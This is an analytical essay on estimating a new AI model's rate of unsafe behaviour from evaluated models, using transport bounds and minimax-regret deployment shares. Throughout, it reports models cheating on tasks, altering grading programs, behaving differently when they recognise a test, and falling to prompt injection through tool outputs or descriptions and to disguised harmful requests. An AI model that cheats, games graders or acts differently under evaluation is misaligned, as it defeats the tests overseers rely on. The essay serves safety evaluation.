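To apply it to AI, we can treat models as the cities and their runs as the residents. Suppose A cheats in 18 per cent of the runs in which it gets stuck and in 2 per cent of the others. It gets stuck in a quarter of its runs, so its overall cheating rate is 6 per cent. In ordinary capability tests, the new model gets stuck in only a tenth of its runs. If it otherwise behaves like A, its cheating rate is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.6 per cent. This calculation needs a log of each run as well as A's overall rate. Dahabreh and colleagues' method similarly needs records of individual trial participants and a sample of the target population's characteristics.

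The adjustment can go wrong if the measured characteristic is only a proxy for the one that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which has no effect on the treatment but is related to age. A New Yorker may be much older or younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same skill, and so may respond differently. Getting stuck could be such a proxy, because a more capable model gets stuck only on the hardest tasks, where cheating may be the only way to finish. If the new model cheats in 65 per cent of those runs, its overall rate is 8.3 per cent, which is above break-even.

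Pearl and Bareinboim show such assumptions in selection diagrams. The analyst draws arrows from causes to effects, then adds a square pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving a square out assumes that the mechanism is the same in both. In the AI example, the calculation still works with a square on "gets stuck", because testers have measured how often each model gets stuck, but not with a square on "cheats when stuck". The data alone can't show where the squares belong. The same figures for language skill could arise because New Yorkers are older or because they learn languages younger, and only the first would require an adjustment.

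With several trials, Dahabreh and colleagues require the treatment to have the same average effect on people with the same characteristics in every trial and in the target population. They also require overlap, which means that every kind of person in the target population could have enrolled in at least one of the trials. For example, a trial of mild high blood pressure and another of severe high blood pressure can together cover a population that includes people with either condition. But if the new model will do tasks that no evaluated model could attempt, there is no overlap for those tasks.

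Comparing the trials after adjustment partly tests the first requirement, because they should agree if it holds. If A and B cheat at very different rates when stuck, the requirement fails for at least one of them. Agreement would not prove that it holds, since nobody has observed how often the new model cheats when stuck.

### A line with limited slopes

Meta-regression assumes that the rate changes in a regular way with the models' characteristics:

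pₖ = β₀ + β₁x₁ₖ + β₂x₂ₖ + …

The same equation, with the same coefficients, must hold for the new model. *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (Ishihara and Kitagawa, 2021) uses this assumption in a very similar problem, where a planner must choose a policy for one population using only studies of other populations. The paper builds on Manski's patient-centred approach and requires the planner to set bounds on every coefficient except β₀.

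Suppose A, B and C score 50, 54 and 59 on a capability index, and the new model scores 54. B was trained by a different method from the other three. The rate rises by 8 percentage points over the 9 index points between A and C, so a straight line gives the new model a rate of 9.6 per cent. The equation has three coefficients (a starting level, a slope for capability and an effect of training method), so it would fit the three evaluated models perfectly whatever their rates were. The perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the rate rises linearly with capability.

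The limits matter when the new model has a feature that none of the evaluated models had, such as a memory that lasts between tasks. The results from A, B and C then place no limit on the coefficient for memory. If the decision maker believes that memory changes the rate by at most 3 points, the range is 6.6 to 12.6 per cent. Ishihara and Kitagawa suggest that a planner who can't think of reasonable limits could take them from a confidence set for the regression. That would not help with memory, because regression can't estimate the effect of a feature that never varied.

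The relationship may also not be a straight line. Rates might rise with capability until developers learn to train the behaviour away, and then fall. A line fitted to models from before the change would predict a further rise.

### Bounded variation

Bounded variation drops the straight line and limits only how fast rates can change:

|pₖ − pₗ| ≤ L × dₖₗ for every pair of models, including the new one.

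Here dₖₗ is the distance between two models, worked out from their characteristics, and L is the largest credible change in the rate per unit of distance. (Economists usually write the constant as C, but L avoids confusion with model C.) Each evaluated model's transport bound is then L times its distance from the new model. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, write the resulting range as

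max(pₖ − L × dₖ) to min(pₖ + L × dₖ),

where dₖ is model k's distance from the new model. This is the same intersection of ranges that Manski uses.

If the decision maker counts B's different training method as 3 points of distance, the new model is 4 points from A, 3 from B and 5 from C. With L = 1, these distances equal the transport bounds used earlier, and the range is 9 to 10 per cent. L now sets all three bounds and also limits how much the evaluated models' rates can differ from one another, so their results can show that L is too small. A and C are 9 points apart and their rates differ by 8 percentage points, so L must be at least 8/9, or about 0.89.

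*Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments* (Stoye, 2012) contains an earlier version of the idea. It limits how much a covariate, such as a patient's age, can affect outcomes. Stoye notes that a covariate with unrestricted effects "leads to a pathological result". Without a limit, results at one age would not constrain results at any other.

Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that the assumption forces two populations with identical recorded characteristics to have identical results, because the distance between them is zero. But no record of a model's characteristics is complete, so two models with the same record may well behave differently. The remedy is to add a fixed allowance for unrecorded differences. With an allowance of 2 points, the transport bounds become 6, 5 and 7, and the range widens from 9–10 to 7–12 per cent, so deploying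 might then be the right decision.

### A mixture of the evaluated models

A different approach needs neither a distance nor a value of L. Zhang, Huang and Imai (2026), in *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, assume that the target is a weighted mixture of populations already studied. For AI models, let pₖ(x) be model k's rate on tasks of type x. The assumption is then

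p(x) = Σ qₖ pₖ(x), where the weights qₖ are at least zero and add up to 1.

One assumption is that the new model's rate on each type of task is a weighted average of the evaluated models' rates, with unknown weights that are the same for every type. The new model's overall rate then lies between the lowest and highest evaluated rates, 6 and 14 per cent. The idea is related to synthetic control, a method economists use to compare one unit, such as a region, with a weighted average of others.

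To choose a single prediction, Zhang and colleagues minimise the largest possible regret, which they define as the squared prediction error beyond that of the best possible predictor. The best prediction is itself a mixture, and its weights minimise

ΣₖΣₗ qₖqₗΓₖₗ − Σₖ qₖΓₖₖ,

where Γₖₗ is the average of pₖ(x) × pₗ(x) over the new model's tasks. When each model has just one rate, this expression is minus the variance of the rates under the weights. Minimising it means spreading the weights as far apart as possible, with half on the lowest rate and half on the highest. The prediction is therefore the midpoint of A and C, 10 per cent, and B gets no weight. This is the best guess for squared error, but deploying an unsafe model and withholding a safe one have different costs, which squared error ignores.

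The assumption that a new model's cheating rate is a mixture of the evaluated models' rates can fail even when the new model matches an evaluated model on each type of task. Suppose half the tasks are coding and half are research. Model A cheats in 2 per cent of coding tasks and 10 per cent of research tasks, B in 10 per cent of each, and C in 20 per cent of coding tasks and 8 per cent of research tasks. A new model as bad as C at coding and as bad as A at research would have an overall rate of 15 per cent. No mixture of the three can produce that rate, because their overall rates are 6, 10 and 14 per cent.

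Zhang and colleagues also allow analysts to cap the weights so that no single source dominates. If no model's weight can exceed one half, the range narrows to 8 to 12 per cent. Deploying would then never beat withholding, so the cap would settle the decision. It therefore needs as much justification as a transport bound, even though it sounds like a technical precaution.

The mixture assumption is not strictly weaker than bounded variation, because a mixture can never be worse than the worst evaluated model. Zhang and colleagues value mixtures because they avoid unsupported extrapolation, which makes sense for a new hospital that resembles those already studied. But a decision maker considering the most capable model yet may worry that it will be worse than every model evaluated so far.

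### No assumption

Without a transport assumption, results from other models don't limit the new model's rate, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The net benefit of deploying then lies between 4 and −46. The largest regret is 46 for deploying and 4 for withholding, so the minimax-regret choice is always to withhold, even if a thousand evaluated models have perfect records.

Ishihara and Kitagawa prove a more extreme version of this result for effects with no natural bounds. If no assumption links the populations, maximum regret is infinite for every rule they consider. It becomes finite once the planner can bound the difference between the target population and that of at least one study.

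### What makes two AI models close?

Of these assumptions, bounded variation makes the most use of partial similarity, but it needs a measure of distance between models, which could be based on several characteristics.

| Characteristic | Why it could matter | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Models from one company often share data and safety training | It only stands in for training practices, which can change |
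| Base model | Products built on the same base start with the same learned behaviour | Customers may not know which base a product uses |
| Capability | A more capable model can do more harm, but may also follow rules better | One index may hide the ability that matters |
| Training method | Rewarding a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat on them | Developers may not publish the details |
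| Safeguards | Filters and monitors can stop bad behaviour | They can change without any change to the model |
| Tools | A model without internet access can't misuse websites | Testers may have given the evaluated models different tools |

The decision maker then has to weigh one characteristic against another. Ishihara and Kitagawa asked whether several countries should adopt job training, using 14 estimates from randomised trials in eight other countries. They measured the distance between each study and each target group by sex, age group, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), economic growth and unemployment. For Japanese women aged 25 or over, a Turkish trial matched the target group on sex, age and OECD membership. But the nearest study by their measure was an American trial of both sexes and all ages, because the United States was much closer to Japan in growth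 and unemployment.

A customer choosing between AI suppliers faces the same problem. A new model may be closer to a competitor's equally capable model than to its own predecessor, or the reverse, depending on how much a difference in capability matters relative to a difference in developer. Their relative importance should also depend on the behaviour. Capability probably matters a great deal for help with cyberattacks, whereas training method may matter more for cheating.

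### Choosing L

Experts can set L by judgement, ideally before they see the results. They may find it easier to say how far the rates of two particular models could differ than to choose L directly. They don't need an exact figure. In the example, the lower end of the range stays at or above 8 per cent as long as L is no more than 1.2, so the experts only have to decide whether they would rule out larger values.

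The alternative is to learn L from the evaluated models by leave-one-out validation. The analyst removes one model, uses the others to predict its result or make a decision about it, and compares the outcome with what testers found. After repeating this for every model, the analyst keeps the value of L that performed best. Ishihara and Kitagawa did this for job training, scoring each value by average welfare across the studies, and arrived at 0.025, which allows the effect on employment to differ by up to 2.5 percentage points per unit of distance.

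Some of their own data fit that value badly. Training raised employment by an estimated 24.5 points among men in Argentina and 0.5 points among women. The two groups differ only in sex, which counts as one unit, so under that value the true effects should differ by at most 2.5 points. The measured gap is 24 points, with a standard error of about 8. Chance could produce one such gap among the 91 pairs of estimates. But even a constant that leads to good decisions on average may be too small for some pairs, and a transport bound has to hold for the pair it is applied to.

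Validation also needs a reasonable number of studies. Ishihara and Kitagawa had only six estimates from four trials of remdesivir, an antiviral drug used against COVID-19. They considered leave-one-out validation unsuitable for so few estimates and set the constant at 0.01, based on a weighted regression. They say they know of no theoretically justified way to choose the constant from data. AI evaluations often have a similarly small sample. For example, AISI's cheating test covered just five models.

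With only three models, the method can be badly misleading. When L is 0.9, the rate for each of A, B and C falls within the range predicted from the other two, but the predicted range for the new model is 9.5 to 9.6 per cent, which is too narrow to be credible.

### Beyond the evaluated models

So far the new model's capability has been within the range of the evaluated models. Now suppose a developer uses the same training method as A and C to train another model, which scores 69, 10 points above C.

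| L | Range for a new model scoring 54 | Range for a new model scoring 69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 to 9.6% | 5 to 23% |
| 1 | 9 to 10% | 4 to 24% |
| 1.5 | 6.5 to 12% | 0 to 29% |
| 2 | 4 to 14% | 0 to 34% |

The ranges for the more capable model are much wider, as they should be, but they still depend on L. Results from the evaluated models can't confirm that L holds between scores of 59 and 69, because none of those models scores between the two. Leaving out C tests a prediction for a model scoring 59 based on models scoring up to 54, and gives no evidence about the next 10 points.

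Predicting each past release using only its predecessors better imitates the real decision. It shows whether a given L would have held for earlier steps in capability. But if ten steps have each implied a minimum value of L, and the next step is a random draw from the same source, there is still a 1 in 11 chance that it will need a larger L than any of the ten. The chance could be higher if developers have changed how they train models.

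A jump in behaviour is the worst case for bounded variation. Suppose that models scoring 62 or more can alter the program that grades their work, and that this raises the rate of cheating from 17 to 40 per cent. A, B and C all score below 62, so their results do not show the jump. With L = 1, the decision maker would expect a rate of at most 24 per cent from the new model, but the true rate would be 40 per cent or more. To allow for a rise of 23 points between two models 1 point apart, L would have to be at least 23. C's range for the new model would then be 0 to 100 per cent, and the evaluated models would no longer help to estimate the new model's rate.

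A separate allowance for possible jumps is better. With L = 1 and an allowance of 25 points, the new model's range is 0 to 49 per cent. The decision maker can sometimes remove the allowance without a safety evaluation, by running a capability test to see whether the new model can alter the grading program. If it can't, this particular jump has not happened and the range goes back to 4 to 24 per cent. If it can, the allowance has to stay, and the decision maker has to use judgement to set its size because no evaluated model had that ability.

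## How much safety results differ between models

One starting point for setting a transport bound is the spread in real models' results on the same test. In 2026, this spread differed greatly between two tests of cheating.

### Cheating rates in two tests

AISI's cheating test, published in July, covered three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, with 475 runs each. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists all five cheating rates.

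| Developer | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

OpenAI's models differ from one another by at most 2.7 percentage points and Anthropic's by at most 1.3. Chance could easily produce gaps of that size with 475 runs per model. The two companies' averages differ by about 4 points, more than three standard errors if the runs are independent. Chance could explain more of that difference if runs on the same exercise tend to have similar results.

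On these figures, a transport bound of 3 points would have covered the difference between any two models from the same developer. Capability would have been a less useful guide, because AISI saw no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. AISI thinks the cheating rate depends substantially on how a developer trains its models. That would explain why models from one company resemble each other, but five models from two companies are too few to test the idea.

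In December, the AI safety firm Gray Swan published a broader test of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which a model cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some pairs of models had similar rates, but some models from the same company had very different ones.

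| Pair | Relation | Rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Same developer and generation | 0.8% and 1.1% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | Different developers | 0.8% and 4.1% | 3.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Same developer, earlier and later version | 14.1% and 4.1% | 10.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Same developer and generation | 8.0% and 18.6% | 10.6 points |
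| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon | Same developer, different generations | 62.8% and 8.0% | 54.8 points |

The 3-point bound fails for three of the four same-developer pairs in this table. The pairs are not a random sample, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a bound. Sampling error can't explain the largest gaps. Gray Swan's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so a 3-point gap could be chance, but Opus 5's rate of 14.1 per cent is well outside the interval.

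The spread is wider partly because Gray Swan tested models from more companies. Four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that Faisal lists scored between 0.8 and 14.1 per cent, a range still about twice as wide as in AISI's test.

The two tests also ranked the companies differently. Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's in AISI's test, but OpenAI's best models cheated less than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's. Both the models and the tasks had changed, so we can't tell from these results which change caused the reversal. But a customer who had concluded in July that Anthropic's models cheat less would have predicted December's results poorly.

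A bound learned from the two GPT-6.2 models also should not be applied elsewhere. Both models' rates are close to zero, so the gap in percentage points has to be small, and it shows little about how far apart two riskier models could be.

### One safety score or several

A decision maker may have results for an evaluated model on one kind of bad behaviour but worry about another. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) scored 20 commercial models on 250 prompts in ten areas. Contreras works for the company that makes the testing tool. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4 to 86.2 per cent safe. Average scores by area varied more, from 24.3 per cent for privacy and impersonation to 95.7 per cent for misinformation, so the area is a better guide to a score than the model.

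In the largest study of this kind, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The benchmarks covered refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and being truthful. Among the 134 models with complete results, one number per model explained 47 per cent of the variation in scores. It would have explained most of the variation if safety were a single quality. Three numbers per model explained 77 per cent, and the team interpreted them as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context.

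Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations of around −0.7 with a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful. So if model A refuses more harmful requests than model B on one test, it probably does so on another, but it may also refuse more harmless ones. Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness, so refusal scores don't help predict which model is more truthful.

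Gray Swan's results show a similar pattern. Google's newest models did worse than the leading models on cheating but were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads while working.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also checked how often two models were practically the same. A test of 40 questions could tell 99.5 per cent of the 8,911 pairs apart on at least one benchmark. Of the 41 pairs it couldn't separate, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same company, although most of the 8,911 pairs must have combined models from different companies. Related models are therefore more likely to score alike. But even in these 41 pairs, the two models gave different results on a median of 1,052 out of about 5,000 questions. Some of these differences are noise, since a model's answer to the same question can vary. The rest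 show that two models with equal scores can fail on different questions, which matters if the mix of tasks in deployment differs from the mix in the test.

### From one version to the next

Developers most often have results for the previous version of the model they are about to release. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, compared three generations of OpenAI models in 14 scripted conversations with people in emotional difficulty. They ran each conversation five times per model, with ten replies per run, and a language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on several aspects of safety.

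| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Overall | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The later models were better at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so the overall score barely moved. Anyone who looked only at that score would have thought the models equivalent.

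Scores in particular situations also changed more than the averages. In a conversation about panic attacks, the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini. In one about a child who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis early on, whereas GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. GPT-5-mini is the smallest model of its generation, so size may explain some of the differences, but a customer switching between the two would face them whatever the cause.

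Safety results have improved with some other version changes and worsened with others. In AISI's test, GPT-5.5 cheated less often than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated slightly more often than GPT-5.5, though both differences are within sampling error. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, while GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two respects in OpenAI's own tests. A developer can't safely assume that each version will be at least as safe as the last.

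A competitor's model can also be the better comparison. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* reports that OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than Claude Opus 4, but that the two Claude models in the tests were often less worrying than three other OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini). The developer's name alone would therefore not have predicted how a new model ranked.

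### Predicting a model from the others

The most direct check is to hide one model's results, predict them from the other models' results, and compare the prediction with the real results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did something close to this. They set aside a random quarter of their models, used the rest to find the most informative questions, and then estimated the hidden models' full scores from their answers to a few questions. On each of three benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to rank the hidden models much as the full test did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

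The method still needs some answers from the hidden model, and the other models' results only make those answers more informative, so this doesn't show that one model's results predict another's. Choosing the hidden model at random also makes the task easier than a real decision, because the remaining models usually include closely related ones.

Leaving out a whole family of models is a harder test. *ModelLens* (2026) did this for a system that recommends models for a task, although it measured general performance, not safety. Leaving out the newer families barely changed one measure of how often a good model appeared in the system's top ten, which was 0.775 without them and 0.767 with them. The loss varied between families. The system could also draw on descriptions of the models, their size and the type of task.

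Nobody appears to have published a similar test for rates of unsafe behaviour. The closest is *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, in which Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection in 13 models from six families. They hid the same malicious text either in the output of a tool the model was using or in the tool's description. Some models were much more vulnerable to text in the output, and others to text in the description.

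The team then tried to predict which route was weaker for each model on a given type of task. A tester who predicts well will attack through the weaker route, so a higher attack success rate means a better prediction.

| How the tester chooses the route | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| From the results of other families | 30.5% |
| Always through the tool's output | 37.5% |
| From other results in the same family | 41.7% |
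| From the same model's results on other types of task | 44.0% |
| From five trial tasks on the model, each attacked both ways | 44.1% |
| With perfect knowledge | 46.5% |

Relying on results from other families was worse than ignoring the evidence and always attacking through the tool's output. Results from the same family helped, but the figure of 41.7 per cent probably overstates how much a model's relatives help. The team left out one model's results on one type of task at a time, so the prediction could still use that model's results on the other types. For the three families with only one model, the prediction used only that model's own results.

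These figures are rough because they come from only 13 models. They also concern which of two routes is weaker, so they don't provide a transport bound for the rate itself. To get one, a developer would have to hold out each family's rates in turn, predict them from the other families' rates, and record the errors. Gray Swan's 20 models would be enough for a first attempt, though several companies have too few models to show how much models within a family differ.

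### Safety training that works only in familiar settings

Even for the same model, safety results on one test can fail to carry over to another. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, tested 11 models on a basic set of harmful requests and on a harder set, made by embedding plain requests from the basic set in other tasks, such as playing a character. The models gave unsafe responses to between 2 and 33 per cent of the basic set, but eight of them did so for more than 40 per cent of the harder set. Many of the models had evidently learned to refuse harmful requests in their usual form but not in disguise.

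GPT-5.4's results in Sakib and colleagues' study are even more lopsided. The model resisted all 403 attacks that came through a tool's output, but when the same text was in the tool's description, the attack succeeded 29.4 per cent of the time on average. This is possibly because OpenAI had trained the model against attacks through tool output, the better-known route, although the study didn't look at training.

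An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, had the opposite weakness. Attacks succeeded 54.9 per cent of the time through the tool's output and 6.8 per cent through its description. GPT-5.4 was therefore about 55 percentage points safer against attacks through the output and 23 points less safe against attacks through the description. A customer who used tests of GPT-4.1 on both routes to predict where GPT-5.4 would be weaker would have chosen the wrong route.

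Bad behaviour may spread more easily than good behaviour. According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August 2026 showing that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If the effects of safety training tend to stay within familiar settings while bad behaviour spreads, a transport bound should extend further above an evaluated model's rate than below it. These studies did not measure the two effects on a common scale, so how much further is a matter of judgement.

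### Different test set-ups

All the comparisons so far are between models that took the same test. Decision makers often have to use results from different testers, and then much of the difference between models can come from the tests themselves. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The same models' measured tendency to cheat was 33.0 per cent with the ordinary instructions and 8.5 per cent with the strictest ones, which banned particular behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure.

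Stricter instructions lowered the average cheating rate by about 25 points, but they made four of the models cheat more. Therefore, a decision maker can't correct for a difference in instructions by subtracting the same number of points from every model's rate.

Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 26.1 per cent of their attempts without cheating and another 15.4 per cent with cheating. An earlier audit by NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, which is about a fiftieth of the 15.4 per cent rate. Taking one model's rate from Kouremetis and another's from NIST would make the second look much safer, even if the two models behaved identically. NIST warns against using its figures this way. It reviewed old test data, in which the models and the number of runs varied between benchmarks, and it says the figures show what its tool detected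 and are not absolute claims about any model.

Safety results also depend on the scoring method. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which replacing the automated judge changed the measured attack success rate by nearly 30 percentage points.

Relying only on which of two models is safer does not help either. When Sakib and colleagues moved their malicious text from the tool's output to its description, 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9 per cent) changed order. That is close to the half expected if the orders on the two routes were unrelated.

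When a test searches for failures, the result also depends on how well the search went. A model can have a low failure rate because it is safe or because the testers missed the scenarios in which it fails. Anthropic cautions that differences between models in its audits might partly arise because it did not find the version of a scenario most likely to bring out the problem.

### Results that go unpublished

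Most public safety data comes from the companies that make the models, and they choose what to report. Kouremetis notes, for example, that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report that accompanies its release) gave a pass rate of nearly 100 per cent on Cybench but no audit for cheating. In Kouremetis's own test, removing the passes that involved cheating cut the average from 41.5 to 26.1 per cent, and some models' pass rates had been up to five times too high. Without an audit, readers can't tell whether Opus 4.6's pass rate is also too high.

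Selection also affects lists of incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from capability evaluations but leaves out some of the cheating attempts that the evaluators found. Such a list is useful for learning what can go wrong, but the number of entries for each model is not a reliable measure of its incident rate.

A less obvious kind of selection happens when developers decide which models to release. Suppose a company's candidate models have true rates of bad behaviour spread evenly between 2 and 14 per cent, and it releases only those below 8 per cent. Outsiders who test the released models will find rates between 2 and 8 per cent, with an average of 5. The company's next untested candidate has an expected rate of 8 per cent, and its true rate could be as high as 14. A transport bound based on the released models would therefore be too small, even if every published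 result were accurate.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a real example of such a filter. Developers can correct for it by including results from the candidates they rejected, but customers and regulators usually don't have those results.

No study seems to have measured how much either kind of selection shifts published safety rates. Gray Swan reduces the problem by publishing every result from its tracker, and it pays for these public evaluations itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, under a written policy on conflicts of interest. A tester that publishes everything can still report only on the models it has been able to test.

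### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how large this effect could be by giving models 196 harmful requests from HarmBench and telling them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every request, the models' estimated strictness rose by a median of 1.69 units and by as much as 3.94. If one unit adds one to the log odds of refusing, the median rise would take a model from refusing half of the requests to refusing about 84 per cent.

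That figure shows what a model can do when it is told that it is in a test and how to respond. A model that worked out for itself that it was being tested might change its behaviour less, or not at all. The team could detect 94 to 97 per cent of the altered runs by combining a check for unusual patterns of answers with a comparison of the model's strictness against an earlier estimate. They did not try these checks on models trained to evade them.

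Evidence that models recognise tests unprompted is harder to quantify. Anthropic found signs of this in some of its audit runs and chose its main examples from runs in which the model didn't mention being in an evaluation. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so this choice doesn't rule out recognition in those examples.

A test could also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks nothing is real may break rules that it would keep in ordinary use. In August 2026, AISI described an incident in which a model under test took action in the real world. The researchers were unsure "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

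A decision maker who suspects test recognition therefore needs an allowance in both directions, unless there is evidence about which way the models lean.

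## Choosing when the range is known exactly

Transport bounds and the other allowances give the decision maker a range for the new model's rate of bad behaviour, p. If the range is 0 to 14 per cent, the net benefit of deploying, 4 − 50p per task, lies between −3 and 4. In this section, L and U are the lower and upper ends of the net benefit range, so L no longer stands for the change in the rate per unit of distance. We assume both ends are exact, ignoring sampling error.

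If L and U are both positive, deploying is right whatever the true rate is, and if both are negative, withholding is right. The choice is difficult only when L is negative and U is positive.

### All or nothing

Suppose the decision maker must deploy to everyone or to no one. Deploying causes regret only if the net benefit is negative, and its largest regret is |L|, the absolute value of the lower end of the range. Withholding causes regret only if the net benefit is positive, and its largest regret is U, the upper end. The minimax-regret choice is therefore to deploy if U is greater than |L|. Here U is 4 and |L| is 3, so the decision maker deploys.

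U is greater than |L| exactly when the midpoint of the range is positive. The net benefit is linear in the rate, so the decision maker can also compare the midpoint of the rates, 7 per cent, with the break-even rate of 8 per cent.

Manski finds the same pattern for a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively, knowing only a range for the patient's risk of disease. The doctor acts as if the risk were at the midpoint of the range under minimax regret, and at the top under maximin. A Bayesian doctor uses the mean of a personal probability distribution. For the new model, the corresponding rates are 7 per cent under minimax regret and 14 per cent under maximin.

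### Deploying to a share of users

A developer can often give the new model to some users and keep the others on the old one. Let a be the share of tasks that the new model handles and B its net benefit per task. The gain over the status quo is then a × B.

If B is positive, it would have been best to deploy to everyone, so the regret is (1 − a)B, which is at most (1 − a)U. If B is negative, it would have been best to withhold, so the regret is a|B|, which is at most a|L|. The largest regret is the greater of

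(1 − a)U and a|L|.

Raising a reduces the first and increases the second, so the greater of the two is smallest when they are equal. Solving (1 − a)U = a|L| gives

a = U/(U + |L|), with a largest regret of U|L|/(U + |L|).

With U = 4 and L = −3, the share is 4/7, or 57 per cent, and the largest regret is 12/7, or about 1.7.

| Share deployed | Regret if the net benefit is 4 | Regret if it is −3 | Largest regret |
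|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 57% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Splitting lowers the maximum regret from 3, the lowest an all-or-nothing choice can achieve, to 1.7. The reduction is at most half, which it reaches when U and |L| are equal. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, explains that treating everyone alike is the best choice in some states and the worst in the others, while a split has some regret in every state but a smaller maximum.

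The formula sets the share equal to the proportion of the range that lies below the break-even rate, here 8 points out of 14. It gives the following shares for some of the ranges worked out earlier.

| Range for the new model's rate | L | U | All-or-nothing choice | Share | Largest regret at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10% | −1 | 3 | Deploy | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0 to 14% | −3 | 4 | Deploy | 57% | 1.7 |
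| 7 to 10% | −1 | 0.5 | Withhold | 33% | 0.33 |
| 7 to 12% | −2 | 0.5 | Withhold | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0 to 100% | −46 | 4 | Withhold | 8% | 3.7 |

In the last row, the decision maker has no transport assumption and so knows nothing about the new model's rate, yet the rule still gives the model to 8 per cent of users. Many people would call that reckless. They would lose little by withholding the model from everyone, because the largest regret would then be 4, only slightly more than the rule's 3.7.

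The old model's welfare may be uncertain too, since testers may have missed some of its bad behaviour. Manski's general formula covers this case. If the old model's welfare lies between α₁ and α₂ and the new model's between β₁ and β₂, the share for the new model is

(β₂ − α₁) / [(α₂ − β₁) + (β₂ − α₁)].

Suppose the old model's welfare could be from −1 to 1 and the new model's from −3 to 4. The share is 5/9, or 56 per cent. The formula assumes that either model could be at its best while the other is at its worst. That may be too cautious for two models that took the same test. If the monitor misses the same kind of cheating in both, the errors partly cancel, and the range for the difference in welfare between the models is narrower.

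### What a share means for an AI model

Montiel Olea and colleagues interpret a share as the proportion of a population that the decision maker randomly assigns to the new policy. A developer could give the new model to 57 per cent of its users, chosen at random. Random selection matters because people who volunteer for a new model may use it for riskier tasks than everyone else. A staged release also qualifies if each stage is a random sample. A customer with a single product could send 57 per cent of its tasks to the new model.

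Another way to randomise is to toss one weighted coin for the whole population. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) treats this as equivalent to a split in its theory, but notes that the two may differ in practice. If the new model is unsafe, a split loses 1.7 per task for certain, while the coin gives a 57 per cent chance of losing 3 per task and a 43 per cent chance of losing nothing. The average loss is the same, but a regulator who wants to limit the actual loss needs the split.

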